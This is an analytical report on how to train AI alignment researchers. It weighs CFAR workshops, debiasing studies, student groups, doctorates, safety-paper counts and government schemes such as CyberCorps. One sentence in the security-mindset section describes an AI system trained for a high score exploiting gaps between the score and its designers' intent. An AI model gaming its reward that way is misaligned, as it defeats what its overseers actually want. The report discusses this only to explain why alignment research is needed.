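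CFAR also worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. It ran workshops for MIRI's summer fellows and, from 2018 to 2020, a series called "AI Risk for Computer Scientists", partly to find recruits for MIRI. Most participants seem to have passed a technical interview before they came. Akash's 2022 proposal for a global talent search used "old CFAR" and MIRI as two of its models.

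CFAR (2017) published case studies of alumni who had gone into AI safety, with guesses at what they would have done otherwise. CFAR acknowledged in its impact report that such guesses are tricky, and they have the same weakness as the job counts from MATS and BlueDot.

### Two of the techniques

In one CFAR technique, a person who notices an important problem sets a timer and spends five minutes trying to solve it before deciding that it is too hard. A researcher whose training runs keep crashing might list every cause she can think of and test the one that is easiest to check. She would soon know whether the exercise had worked.

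The other, "internal double crux", is harder to check. Salamon (2022), in *Comment reply*, says she based it partly on how mathematicians read textbooks. Readers may follow a proof and accept the theorem but still not see why it has to be true, so they argue with themselves until they do. At the AI workshops, participants spent about 90 minutes applying this to the question of whether AI risk is real. They went back and forth between their gut expectations and their abstract reasoning, using each to respond to the other, and tried to reach a view that fit both.

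Salamon gave the exercise a prominent place largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. She now suspects that it often helped people talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe. One man, whom she calls Bob, had burnt out doing AI safety work. After a session with her, he said he was no longer very worried about burning out again. He went back to the work and burnt out badly about a year later. Salamon says she has several similar stories. They show why a feeling of inner agreement is poor evidence that someone has reached the right answer, though we can't infer from them how often the technique failed.

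### Security mindset

Kross's example of a supposedly unteachable skill was security mindset. In *The Security Mindset*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) argues that security people think about how to make things fail, whereas good engineers think about how to make them work. His example is an ant farm he once opened with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to send to the company, which would post some to the address on it. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

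Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One reply was that engineers mostly plan for floods, lightning and heavy loads, whereas security professionals plan for an intelligent opponent looking for the weak point. Planning for an opponent is closer to what alignment needs, because an AI system trained to get a high score can exploit any gap between the score and what its designers wanted.

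MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, divides security skill into two parts. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. An ordinary paranoid who imagines a thief reading a website's password file encrypts the file, but then has to protect the key. Someone with the harder skill redesigns the system to store only scrambled versions of the passwords, which can confirm a login but are very hard to convert back. This design is safer because it relies on fewer assumptions. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky argues that the harder skill matters most when a system is so new that its builders can't look up best practice.

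Schneier suspects that cryptography is far easier to teach than a security mindset. Yudkowsky's fictional expert calls the mindset "not entirely effable" and thinks that if a few maxims were enough, the internet would look very different. Tadayoshi Kohno nevertheless tried to teach it in an undergraduate course at the University of Washington, where students posted security reviews of everyday things such as pill boxes and dormitory rooms. One student realised that a car dealership had handed over her car after she gave only a surname. Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset* sets a similar exercise, with one post due before the mid-term break and another after it. A reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue doubted that the two parts of the mindset it describes differ in kind, and thought they were more likely points on a continuum.

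None of these writers measured anything. A student who posts a clever observation for course credit can think like an attacker when asked. But security mindset is supposed to be a habit, so it matters more whether she does it unprompted at work. One company founder commented that he couldn't build a system and look for ways to break it on the same day. If many people are like him, it may be cheaper for a laboratory to have a few specialists attack everyone's designs than to teach the habit to every researcher.

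### What changed for CFAR's participants

CFAR's most careful attempt to measure its own effect is a before-and-after survey. Keys reports in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that 196 people answered questions shortly before a workshop and 135 of them answered again about a year later. The table gives some of the results as d, the change measured in standard deviations. A d of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

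| Measure | Change (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| A test of logical reasoning | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Conversations about biases and strategy | 0.02 | No |
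| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The clearest gains are in how participants described themselves. The two largest effects in the table are for planning for obstacles and putting emotions to use. Keys warns that the workshop taught participants to approve of both, so they may have changed their opinion of the right answer more than their behaviour.

The study had no control group. CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, but thought it too expensive to find hundreds of interested people and keep half of them away for a year. Keys checked other explanations for the gains. People who answered after fifteen months had improved no more than those who answered after six, which counts against the explanation that people steadily improve with age. Extra reminders raised the response rate for two workshops to 88%, and the average gain for those workshops matched everyone else's. If non-respondents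 didn't change at all, which is a pessimistic assumption, the effects would still be 69% as large. It is harder to rule out that people sign up when they feel stuck and would have recovered anyway.

The reasoning test is the most relevant measure for a school that wants to produce better researchers. Participants were told that Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and that Anne is looking at George, who is not married. They were then asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married, but most people say they can't tell. Before the workshop, 34% of participants got it right, compared with 43% after it. These were different groups of about 60 people each, so the study could reliably detect only a rise of at least about 25 percentage points. The study also looked for three common biases but found no clear sign of them even before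 the workshop, so it could hardly have found a reduction. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether CFAR improved anyone's reasoning.

### Debiasing and forecasting experiments

Psychologists have had better results with narrower training. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave people a single session with either a computer game or an instructional video. One experiment dealt with confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the tendency to see bias in others but not oneself, and the tendency to explain behaviour by character rather than circumstances. A second covered three other biases. The games immediately reduced measured bias by at least 32% and the videos by at least 19%. In the first experiment, according to Cass Business School's *Video Games That Can Improve Your Decision Making in a Single Visit*, the game's effect fell from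 46% to 35% over the following months, while the video's stayed at about 20%.

These effects are large for such short training, but the participants knew they were in a study of bias, and the tests covered the biases they had just learned about. Detecting transfer, which is the use of a trained skill on tasks unlike those used in training, requires a different kind of experiment.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports a test of a game meant to reduce confirmation bias. The participants were 290 graduate students, most of them on business degrees. They all played the game at some point in their course and solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without being told that the case had anything to do with bias. The timetable determined whether they played the game before or after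 the case. Those who had already played the game were 19% less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their first hypothesis (some accounts give 29%). Timetabling is a less reliable way to assign students than a lottery, and the study used one case at one school. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* also cautions that other researchers need to replicate the effect in other domains.

Simply telling people to be careful seems to do much less. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026), researchers asked 293 people to judge how likely it was that a suspect, who was innocent, had committed a crime. They told some to concentrate on the evidence rather than the suspect, some to try to prove themselves wrong, and some to do both. None of these instructions made the judgements more accurate. The researchers suggest that the instructions were too brief to change an entrenched habit,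 or made the task more mentally demanding.

Forecasting offers a tougher test, because predictions can be checked against what happened. The Good Judgment Project entered a four-year tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events. It randomly assigned some of them to a training module on topics such as base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. The project used Brier scores, which in their simplest form are (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happened scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and lower is better. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that trained forecasters' scores were 6 to 11% better than those of the control group. If an untrained forecaster averages 0.20, a trained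 one would average about 0.18, which is a small gain, but the training took less than an hour.

Training in one subject rarely improves performance in a distant one. In a 2017 review of studies of chess, music and working-memory training, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet found that the apparent benefits for other abilities shrank towards zero in the better-designed experiments. Statistics may be a partial exception, because its principles apply to so many subjects. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (2015), Aczel, Bago and colleagues used analogies to teach people about ten biases and tested them four weeks later. The study had 154 participants, including comparison groups, and the analogies helped only with tasks that depended on statistical principles. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes an older study in which social science students'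 statistical reasoning improved more over the course of their degrees than that of humanities or natural science students.

Some of this applies directly to research. A researcher who checks whether her own prompts caused an exciting result is resisting confirmation bias, which is close to what Sellier and colleagues tested. Forecasting training should help her estimate which experiments will work. CFAR's gains in happiness and conscientiousness might help her finish a project, but they are weak evidence about whether it was worth starting. No experiment described here measured how well people choose research problems, the ability that supporters of a rationality school most want to improve. The evidence supports adding a few hours of statistics, forecasting and debiasing to an existing fellowship, but not yet building a school around them.

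### Practice with faster feedback

Salamon partly blames CFAR's disappointing progress on poor feedback about whether its classes worked. Instructors kept classes they believed in and that students liked and seemed changed by, but they seldom checked whether a class helped anyone solve a difficult problem outside CFAR. AI safety couldn't provide that check because it took too long to see whether anything had helped, although she thinks the programmes that supported MIRI's research sometimes provided it.

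Raemon started with exercises that have known answers, using *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need little formal physics. He worked on each puzzle until he was 95% confident of his answer, checked it, and then wrote down how he could have thought better. He also asked whether he was improving at the puzzles in general and whether the practice helped in his job. *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*, his later series on the project, adds an exercise closer to real work, in which people predict how their own plans will turn out and learn how often they are right.

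A reader objected that feedback works well in engineering, where the goal is known, but badly in a young science, where researchers are still working out what to look for. In such a science, relying on quick feedback could worsen the streetlight problem that Wentworth describes. The objection is fair for a whole research programme run this way but weaker for a few weeks of practice, because even a very original theorist has to notice when an argument has failed.

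The bigger worry is whether the skills transfer to other kinds of work. Someone discussing one of Raemon's later workshops doubted that planning moves in the puzzle game *Baba Is You* has much to do with planning a project. Raemon has proposed testing for transfer by having a large group spend months on hard problems from several very different fields, in random order. If people who meet a problem late in the programme do better than those who meet the same problem early, they have learned something general. His plan includes a control group, which matters because some people improve just by getting used to puzzles.

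### Deference and harm

A programme that teaches people how to think has more influence over them than one that teaches PyTorch. Salamon writes that at the AI workshops she wanted participants to be impressed by MIRI's thinking, since MIRI couldn't discuss its private research. She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept her own opinions to herself when they conflicted with MIRI's and seemed likely to be wrong. She thinks this made honest conversation harder. She also warns that any group whose instructors claim to fix psychological problems can start treating a member's doubts as a problem to be fixed when they get in the way of the cause.

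One commenter on the *CFAR update* wrote that CFAR had often helped people, himself included, but had also fairly often damaged their judgement, because it didn't treat newcomers as people who could shape the group's ideas. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR for three years until 2019, said he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending. He alleged that some staff put agendas, often undisclosed, ahead of participants' interests, though he thought more than 95% of participants had no such trouble.

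Salamon rejects the charge that staff neglected their duty of care. She says she generally told people when she was interested in recruiting them for AI safety. Another person who had worked with her broadly agreed, and recalled that CFAR's website openly described the AI workshops as recruitment for MIRI. Sabien didn't describe particular incidents, so outsiders can't settle this part of the dispute. Salamon does accept that she harmed some people, mostly outside the ordinary workshops, by pressing on parts of their thinking that couldn't withstand it, and that others probably suffered subtle damage.

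CFAR stopped its ordinary workshops in 2020. Kingsley (2025) records four experimental ones in the Czech Republic in 2022 and a small one in June 2025. CFAR then announced two pilots, for November 2025 and January 2026. It now calls itself "a" rather than "the" Center for Applied Rationality, to avoid seeming like the sole authority. Its staff, all part-time, invite participants to bring their own ideas about good thinking. Fees range from $2,000 to $5,000, with a refund for anyone who regrets coming. The announcement advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first.

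These changes address the tone of the workshops and some of the risks, but Salamon still lists the lack of practical checks on people's new ways of thinking as unsolved. The problem would be harder for a state-funded school, because its teachers could influence a student's grades, references and first job for years, while a CFAR workshop lasts less than a week. The school should at least have outside examiners and keep the people who teach judgement out of hiring decisions.

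### A study that could settle the question

A good experiment could start with people whom a fellowship has already accepted. Researchers would assign them at random to four weeks of rationality training or four weeks of extra technical study, and both groups would then do the same fellowship. The comparison course is necessary because four weeks of almost anything among able colleagues might help. The researchers would choose the outcomes in advance:

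- **Forecasts.** Each fellow reads descriptions of 50 alignment experiments with unpublished results and gives probabilities for what happened. Brier scores show who judged best.
- **A hidden flaw.** A month into the fellowship, everyone analyses a dataset in which the correct answers have leaked into the prompts. Nobody mentions it, and the researchers count who notices. This would test security mindset as a habit.
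- **Choice of problem.** Senior researchers from rival schools of thought rate each fellow's next research proposal without knowing who had which training. Two years later, other raters judge the resulting work.
- **Deference.** Fellows answer disputed questions privately before and after the training. If the trained group moves towards its instructors' opinions but doesn't forecast any better, that is a warning sign.

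A study needs about 15.7/d² people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. An effect of 0.3 would take 174 people per group, or 348 in all, about as many fellows as MATS could take in a year. Studies that use ratings of proposals need more people because experts disagree. If half of the variation in ratings is noise, the measured effect would fall to 0.21, and the study would need about 350 people per group, or 700 in all, roughly two years of fellows.

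A year of training for both groups would cost about £3.4 million at around £9,700 a person, the rough estimate for ARENA's five weeks. That is a lot for a charity but very little for a government considering a school system. A disappointing result wouldn't rule out a benefit for beginners, since fellowships already select people with fairly good judgement. A second trial could test this with students on an introductory course such as BlueDot's.

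## University groups, doctorates and a dedicated university network

Kross wanted a new network of universities to teach rationality and alignment together. At existing universities, student-run groups already introduce other students to alignment, and professors supervise doctorates in it. The case for a new network therefore depends on what these groups and doctorates can't do.

### Student groups

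Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) started in spring 2022. A year later, The Harvard Crimson reported that the group had 35 members and about 50 more students in its introductory programme. Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) described about 60 students doing research and reading together, and AISST has since reported around 95 members.

Newcomers usually begin with an unpaid reading group that organisers call a fellowship. AISST's *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* offered weekly two-hour meetings with a meal, where students did all the reading on the spot. Online groups met for an hour after an hour of reading. Members who stay on can use an office at any time, go to weekend workshops and meet people from AI companies and research groups. In the summer of 2024, AISST members released more than 24 technical papers and works on governance. Harvard students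 often do research with professors or in summer jobs, so some of that work would probably exist without the group.

Open Philanthropy used to fund most of these groups directly, but in 2025 it handed this work to Kairos, the fieldbuilding organisation that also runs SPAR. Through its Pathfinder Fellowship, Kairos gives a group $500 to start, pairs its organisers with experienced ones, and then pays for expenses such as meals and rooms from an agreed budget. In autumn 2025, Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. Pathfinder has grown from supporting 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Coefficient Giving has since given Kairos $50 million for two years, which also has to cover SPAR, workshops and a planned incubator for new organisations.

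The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, found groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. It looks for students who could start new ones and offers to do some of the early organising, because founders have to speak in public and give up a lot of time. But Gertler warns that groups easily fall apart without strong organisers, and every good organiser eventually graduates.

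The most detailed outcome data come from the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, which published these figures for its introductory courses in 2025–26.

| Course | Autumn: applied | Autumn: accepted | Spring: applied | Spring: accepted | Still attending at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 150 | about 58 | 88 | 68 | 50% |
| Policy | 94 | about 22 | 27 | 21 | 85% |

During the year, more than 15 members got paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety. That is about one for every eleven students accepted, but some of them had joined in earlier years, and several went on to further training at programmes such as MATS. The organisers noticed that almost everyone who went far had been interested in AI safety early on. Yixiong and Parv report in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that in the previous year, fewer than 20% of students who took the introductory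 course became engaged members.

The Georgia Tech group has had much less success with advanced training. About 40 people joined its study groups based on ARENA's material, and only two still work with the organisers. The organisers supervised six research projects and expect two to produce something publishable. Participants and organisers ran short of time, and few professors at the university worked on safety. At the University of Chicago, experienced students manage beginners' projects, so the projects need less time from outside mentors, though they still need some.

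Groups seem to be good at finding people and keeping in conversation with them. Parv became an organiser at Georgia Tech after a dinner with Yixiong, went on to a fellowship, and is now chief of staff at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The group's leaders hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with new people and consider these the most underused tool organisers have.

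Kairos has traced about 80 people from its programmes to full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. It had already supported more than 900 people by autumn 2025, so the share is below 9%, although many of the others are still studying. Kairos believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of the 80, partly because many had been in no other programme. That is better evidence than a job count alone, but some of them might have entered the field without Kairos. The Seeding Initiative cites a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. Such a survey can't include students who joined a group and then lost interest.

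Counting placements may also miss the most valuable results. Gertler notes that MATS began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. One organisation like that could matter more than all 80 of Kairos's placements, and bringing its founders together might cost only a few hundred dollars in pizza.

### What a doctorate adds

A PhD provides the years of supervised practice that Georgia Tech's beginners lacked. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan recommend one to people who want to become research leads, who come up with research ideas, choose among them and decide how to respond to the results. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often see immediately that it won't work. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets far more feedback on her judgement than someone who works alone and completes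 two projects a year.

Fellowships offer the same kind of feedback for a shorter time. At one meeting a week for 48 weeks a year, a MATS fellow who stays for fifteen months has about 60 meetings with a mentor, and a doctoral student has about 240 over five years. The doctoral student can also learn from other professors, postdoctoral researchers and older students. In many departments she has three to five years of funding and considerable freedom, enough to try two or more risky ideas. Gleave and colleagues don't recommend a PhD to someone who mainly wants to run experiments, because they think that person will learn faster as an engineer on a good team.

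*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by a researcher who left a German doctoral programme, complains that academics often ask whether a project would make a popular paper before they ask whether it would make AI safer. Gleave and colleagues largely agree. They think a PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but teaches them very little about judging whether the result will matter for safety. They advise students to learn this elsewhere, through workshops, internships and visits to places where safety researchers work.

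One commenter argued that many doctorates teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD with a supervisor who doesn't do honest, high-quality work. Gleave replied that even under an imperfect supervisor, students learn to compare their method with a simple baseline, repeat runs with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. He often finds these practices missing from the work of AI safety researchers who have had neither a PhD nor close mentoring. He admitted that strict admissions might explain why most of the PhD students he has known turned out well. An easy way to check part of his claim would be to count how often these practices appear in papers by researchers with a PhD, close mentoring or neither.

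Doctoral students also have limited computing power and can't see inside the newest commercial models. The researcher who left the German programme calls computing power a "medium-sized" problem, but regularly gave up on ideas for lack of it. Students can often demonstrate an idea on a small model and hope that a company tries it on a large one. Interpretability, benchmarks and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) also need less computing power than training a leading model. A donor can buy a department more computing time, but only a developer can grant access to its unreleased models. The lack of access is a good reason to prefer a job at an AI company, but a weaker reason to prefer a fellowship, because even OpenAI's own fellows don't get access to its internal systems.

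Another objection is that a PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* answers that students can leave if something better comes up, though leaving may upset a supervisor and make them warier of the next student interested in safety.

For a funder, one advantage of doctorates is that a student who cares about safety is more likely to add a person to the field by taking a PhD place than by taking a job at an AI safety organisation. The organisation would usually have hired another committed applicant, whereas an ordinary computer science department might have given the place to someone with no interest in safety. The department, a research council or a state-funded doctoral training centre also pays for most of the doctorate. Universities normally require their professors to have a doctorate, so any plan to expand alignment teaching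 will depend on people having done one.

### Most new safety papers come from outside the dedicated programmes

Universities may already be producing more safety research than you would expect from the job counts. In July 2026, a small team with a grant from BlueDot published a classification of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

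| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The team then searched the full text of the safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check every match. Fellowships such as MATS counted even if they appeared only in the acknowledgements.

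In 2019 the team found such a link for 5 of the 9 safety papers. In 2026 it found one for 150 of the 954 whose full text it could retrieve, or 16%. About 800 of the 945 additional papers had no detected link. The team thinks it missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

Dedicated programmes may have had an influence even where no link was found. For example, a doctoral student might have discovered the subject through a campus group and never mentioned it in a paper. The team also searched only for organisations on its own list, so a university laboratory that has worked on safety for years could count as an outsider.

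The boundary of "safety" is uncertain too, because a model given only an abstract relies partly on how researchers describe their work. A researcher who tested image classifiers against malicious inputs in 2019 may now do similar work on chatbots and call it safety. Still, the trend is unlikely to come from one badly written prompt, because *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports a similar rise across a different set of conferences, from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The July figures for those years are 0.7% and 6.1%.

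Academics probably wrote a large part of this work. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) examined AI preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Of the 2024 preprints whose authors' affiliations were known, 64% were purely academic and 8% were purely from industry. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared selected universities and companies from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities published 438 papers on safety and reliability, or 14% of their generative AI papers, while the companies published 255, or 20% of theirs.

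These results weaken the case for funding mass training. Hundreds of researchers whose papers show no sign of a fellowship seem to have started in safety or moved into it. A funder might achieve more by improving what those researchers work on than by training new ones, and the paper reporting the July count recommends something similar.

The growth is uneven, however. Interpretability makes up 28% of the safety papers since 2019, and adversarial robustness and red-teaming make up another 25% combined. Only 27 of the 2,328 papers concern agent foundations, and nine concern AI control. Researchers in both areas publish a lot in reports and on forums, which the count excludes, but ordinary departments don't seem to be taking up either subject quickly. If Wentworth is right that the field neglects its hardest problems, more growth of this kind won't correct that.

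### What a new network would need

A network that aims to produce g doctoral graduates a year needs g × L / s professors, where L is the length of the degree in years and s is the number of students each professor supervises at a time. If degrees take five years and each professor supervises five students, the network needs as many professors as it has graduates each year. Producing 200 graduates a year would therefore need 200 professors, which is twice the number of mentors at MATS in summer 2026 and a third of the technical staff that McAleese counted in 2025.

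Most of these professors would have to leave their present jobs, whereas mentoring a fellow takes an hour or two a week. Hiring them from safety organisations would initially reduce the field's existing research and mentoring. Hiring from neighbouring subjects would reduce it less, but those professors would first have to learn about alignment. Undergraduate teaching is easier to staff, since someone can teach linear algebra well without knowing anything about alignment.

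Hiring professors is riskier than choosing mentors at MATS, because a poor mentor affects a few fellows for a few months, while a professor with a permanent post could stay for thirty years. In such a divided field, the first hiring committee might determine which views dominate the network for a generation. Separate committees at each university would reduce that risk, provided that their members didn't all come from the same few organisations.

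The network could eventually train its own staff. If it produced 200 graduates a year and a tenth of them became professors there, it would gain 20 professors a year. None would be ready before the sixth year, and most universities would want them to gain more experience first.

Accreditation, an outside body's formal confirmation that a university meets certain standards, would add another delay. Cliffipedia's *University of Austin* explains that an American university can't be accredited until at least one class has graduated. Until then, its students can't get federal financial aid. The article traces the idea for the University of Austin, a small private university in Texas, to a meeting in May 2021. Another encyclopaedia article, also titled *University of Austin*, records that the first students arrived in September 2024 and that a year later there were 150 students and 34 academic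 staff. On an ordinary four-year degree, the first class will graduate in 2028, seven years after the founders met. The university gave its first two classes free tuition and later made tuition free for everyone, so its donors have to make up for the lost fees.

The University of Austin teaches liberal arts and became controversial as soon as its founders announced it, so it isn't an exact model for a research university. But the accreditation rule is the same whatever a university teaches. Charles Clotfelter, who has written about American colleges, said in a Higher Ed Dive article on the plan that starting a new university is "just really hard to do."

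The degree matters most to students who end up outside alignment. The researcher who quit the German PhD says that AI safety employers care much more about good work than about degrees. Government agencies, large organisations and employers in other industries care more about credentials. A strong applicant with an offer from an established university would take a risk by choosing an unaccredited one, and would probably want a well-known supervisor or a generous stipend in return. A partner university could award the degrees instead, but the network would then look a lot like a set of research centres at existing universities.

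Graduates would also need jobs. If the 604 technical positions in McAleese's count grow by 21% a year, the field will add about 127 in the following year, too few for 200 new PhD graduates even if nobody else applied. After ten years at that rate, there would be about 4,000 positions and roughly 700 new ones a year, and the network's graduates would have little trouble finding work. Supporters of a network are therefore counting on a decade of steady job growth. Some graduates could become professors elsewhere, but others would probably join capabilities teams, which want many of the same skills.

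### Posts in existing departments

A funder could instead pay existing departments to hire alignment professors. Universities already have accreditation, undergraduate courses and students, and they can create posts one at a time as good candidates appear. Suppose a professor, five doctoral students and their computing cost $1 million a year. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would need $25 million to support the post permanently, while a ten-year grant would cost $10 million. A budget of $100 million a year, the minimum for a megaproject, would support 100 posts. By the formula above, they would eventually produce about 100 graduates a year. A new network would pay for the same people plus land, buildings and administration.

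Existing departments would want professors who publish in prestigious places, so the pressure to write popular papers would remain. A permanent endowment might also end up funding other work if the professor, or a successor, changed subject. Ten-year grants with a review halfway would give the funder more influence. Funding three or four posts in one place would let students learn from more than one person who understands alignment. Open Philanthropy's call for training projects wouldn't suit this kind of funding, because Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to use the programme to pay for a laboratory's general research.

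The number of safety papers is growing rapidly, so some departments may already plan to hire interpretability researchers. Such a department could accept a donor's money and spend its own on something else. Donors would have more effect if they paid for neglected subjects such as agent foundations, which departments probably wouldn't support otherwise. Those subjects are also the best argument for a separate institution, where mathematicians could work for years without conference deadlines. But the eight people in McAleese's count are too few to staff a network of universities, though they could staff one small institute.

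Some professors can be persuaded without a new post. In 2024–25 the Georgia Tech organisers complained that no professor there was actively interested in AI safety. The following year they met individually with about eight, and at least six professors have now promised to contribute to a research centre. The dean of computing has given permission to go ahead. Verbal promises are easy to make, so a funder could sensibly offer the centre two or three posts next and see how many of the professors move their own students onto safety projects.

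## Government-funded schools and national programmes

A grant for two or three posts at Georgia Tech would pay for research, which would then employ and train people. A government can also pay for training directly, through schools and scholarships, and leave graduates to find jobs. Kross's list includes both kinds of spending: a school system to train researchers and a guaranteed income to support them afterwards while they work on alignment.

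### Paying for students or paying for research

Most research money goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years, so at first a bigger research budget mostly increases competition for existing scientists. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that US government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what this spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. Private firms that get none of the money also have to pay the higher salaries, so they may do less research.

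The economist Paul Romer argued in 2000 that the United States had subsidised the demand for scientists without checking whether universities would supply more of them. He thought that colleges had little reason to expand their science courses and that doctoral programmes told applicants too little about their job prospects. He proposed grants for colleges that raised their share of science graduates, fellowships that students could take to any university, and public exams to measure what students had learned.

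A simple model shows when a larger salary budget works better than a school, and vice versa. Let e be the percentage rise in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%. If the whole budget goes on salaries, multiplying it by B multiplies the number of researchers by B^(e/(1+e)). If a school instead multiplies the number of people willing to work at any given salary by S, and the budget stays the same, the number of researchers is multiplied by S^(1/(1+e)) and pay falls.

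| e | Researchers if the budget doubles | Pay if the budget doubles | Researchers if a school doubles the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +12% | +78% | +78% |
| 0.5 | +26% | +59% | +59% |
| 1 | +41% | +41% | +41% |
| 3 | +68% | +19% | +19% |

Funding schools works better than funding research when e is below 1, and worse when it is above 1. Goolsbee and Romer were writing about science as a whole, where e is low because there are few places outside science to recruit a physicist from. Alignment is a small field next to several very large ones, so grants can attract people who already work in machine learning, mathematics or economics. For people who run experiments, e is probably well above 1. It is likely much lower for people who can lead a team, so extra money for them could mostly raise their pay.

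The model also assumes that everyone willing to work at the going salary finds a job. Alignment already has trained people waiting for jobs, so funding more jobs can increase the number of researchers without raising pay much.

However, a rapid rise in research funding can create more demand for grants than later budgets can meet. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. Universities built laboratories and hired scientists whose salaries depended on grants. Those scientists trained students who soon wanted grants of their own. Then the budget stopped growing and inflation reduced what it could buy. Applications nearly doubled between 1998 and 2006, and the share that succeeded fell from about 30% to about 20%.

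The NIH money did produce more scientists, but many of them finished training only after the growth had ended. A government that doubled its alignment spending in five years and then held it flat could get a similar result. Slower growth sustained for fifteen years would be kinder to the students and would probably waste less of their training.

### The National Defense Education Act

The National Defense Education Act, a well-known US government programme for training scientists, was a reaction to the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. President Eisenhower signed it in September 1958. It authorised about $1 billion over four years, most of it for education rather than research.

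The largest item was $295 million for student loans. A student could borrow up to $1,000 a year at 3% interest, and the government cancelled a tenth of the debt for each year the borrower then taught in a public school, up to half of the total. Other parts of the act paid for school laboratories, language teaching, and tests and counsellors to find able pupils.

The act also created 5,500 doctoral fellowships over four years. Each lasted up to three years and paid the student $2,000 in the first year, rising to $2,400 in the third. The university could receive up to $2,500 a year per fellow. Universities could use the fellowships only in new or expanded doctoral programmes, and applicants who wanted to teach in higher education had priority. The government was therefore funding future teachers as well as researchers, outside the departments that already had the most students. Alignment has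 too few people who can supervise others, so these two conditions may be the most useful part of the act to copy.

American universities awarded fewer than 10,000 doctorates in 1960 and nearly 30,000 in 1970. It is hard to say how much of this growth came from the act, because there was no comparison group without the fellowships. Over the same years, the government also spent heavily on space and defence research, undergraduate numbers rose quickly, and some men stayed in graduate school to avoid the military draft.

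The physics boom ended when the government cut defence research. According to the historian David Kaiser, 1,053 physicists competed for 53 jobs through the American Institute of Physics' placement service in 1971. Students who started doctorates in 1966 had good reason to expect a job. Government funding for their training didn't protect them from the problem that NIH later faced, because demand for their work also depended on government budgets.

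### CyberCorps and the duty to serve

The US National Defense Education Act of 1958 forgave part of teachers' student loans but didn't oblige anyone to teach. CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, a US programme set up in 2000, funds students' training in return for a service obligation, which is a duty to work in a named sector for a set time. It is the closest working model for a national alignment school because it trains people in cybersecurity, a scarce technical skill that private companies also want.

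The programme's first cohort, in 2001, had 31 students, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF, 2021), which runs it with two other federal bodies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the programme had awarded $621 million to some 4,700 people by about 2022. That comes to about $132,000 each.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service programme through universities, which choose the students. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes up to three years of support, followed by a government cybersecurity job for the same length of time. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require graduates to start work within 18 months and finish their service within five years. NSF's *NSF Federal Cyber Scholarship-for-Service Program (CyberCorps® SFS)* (2023) sets standards for repayment.

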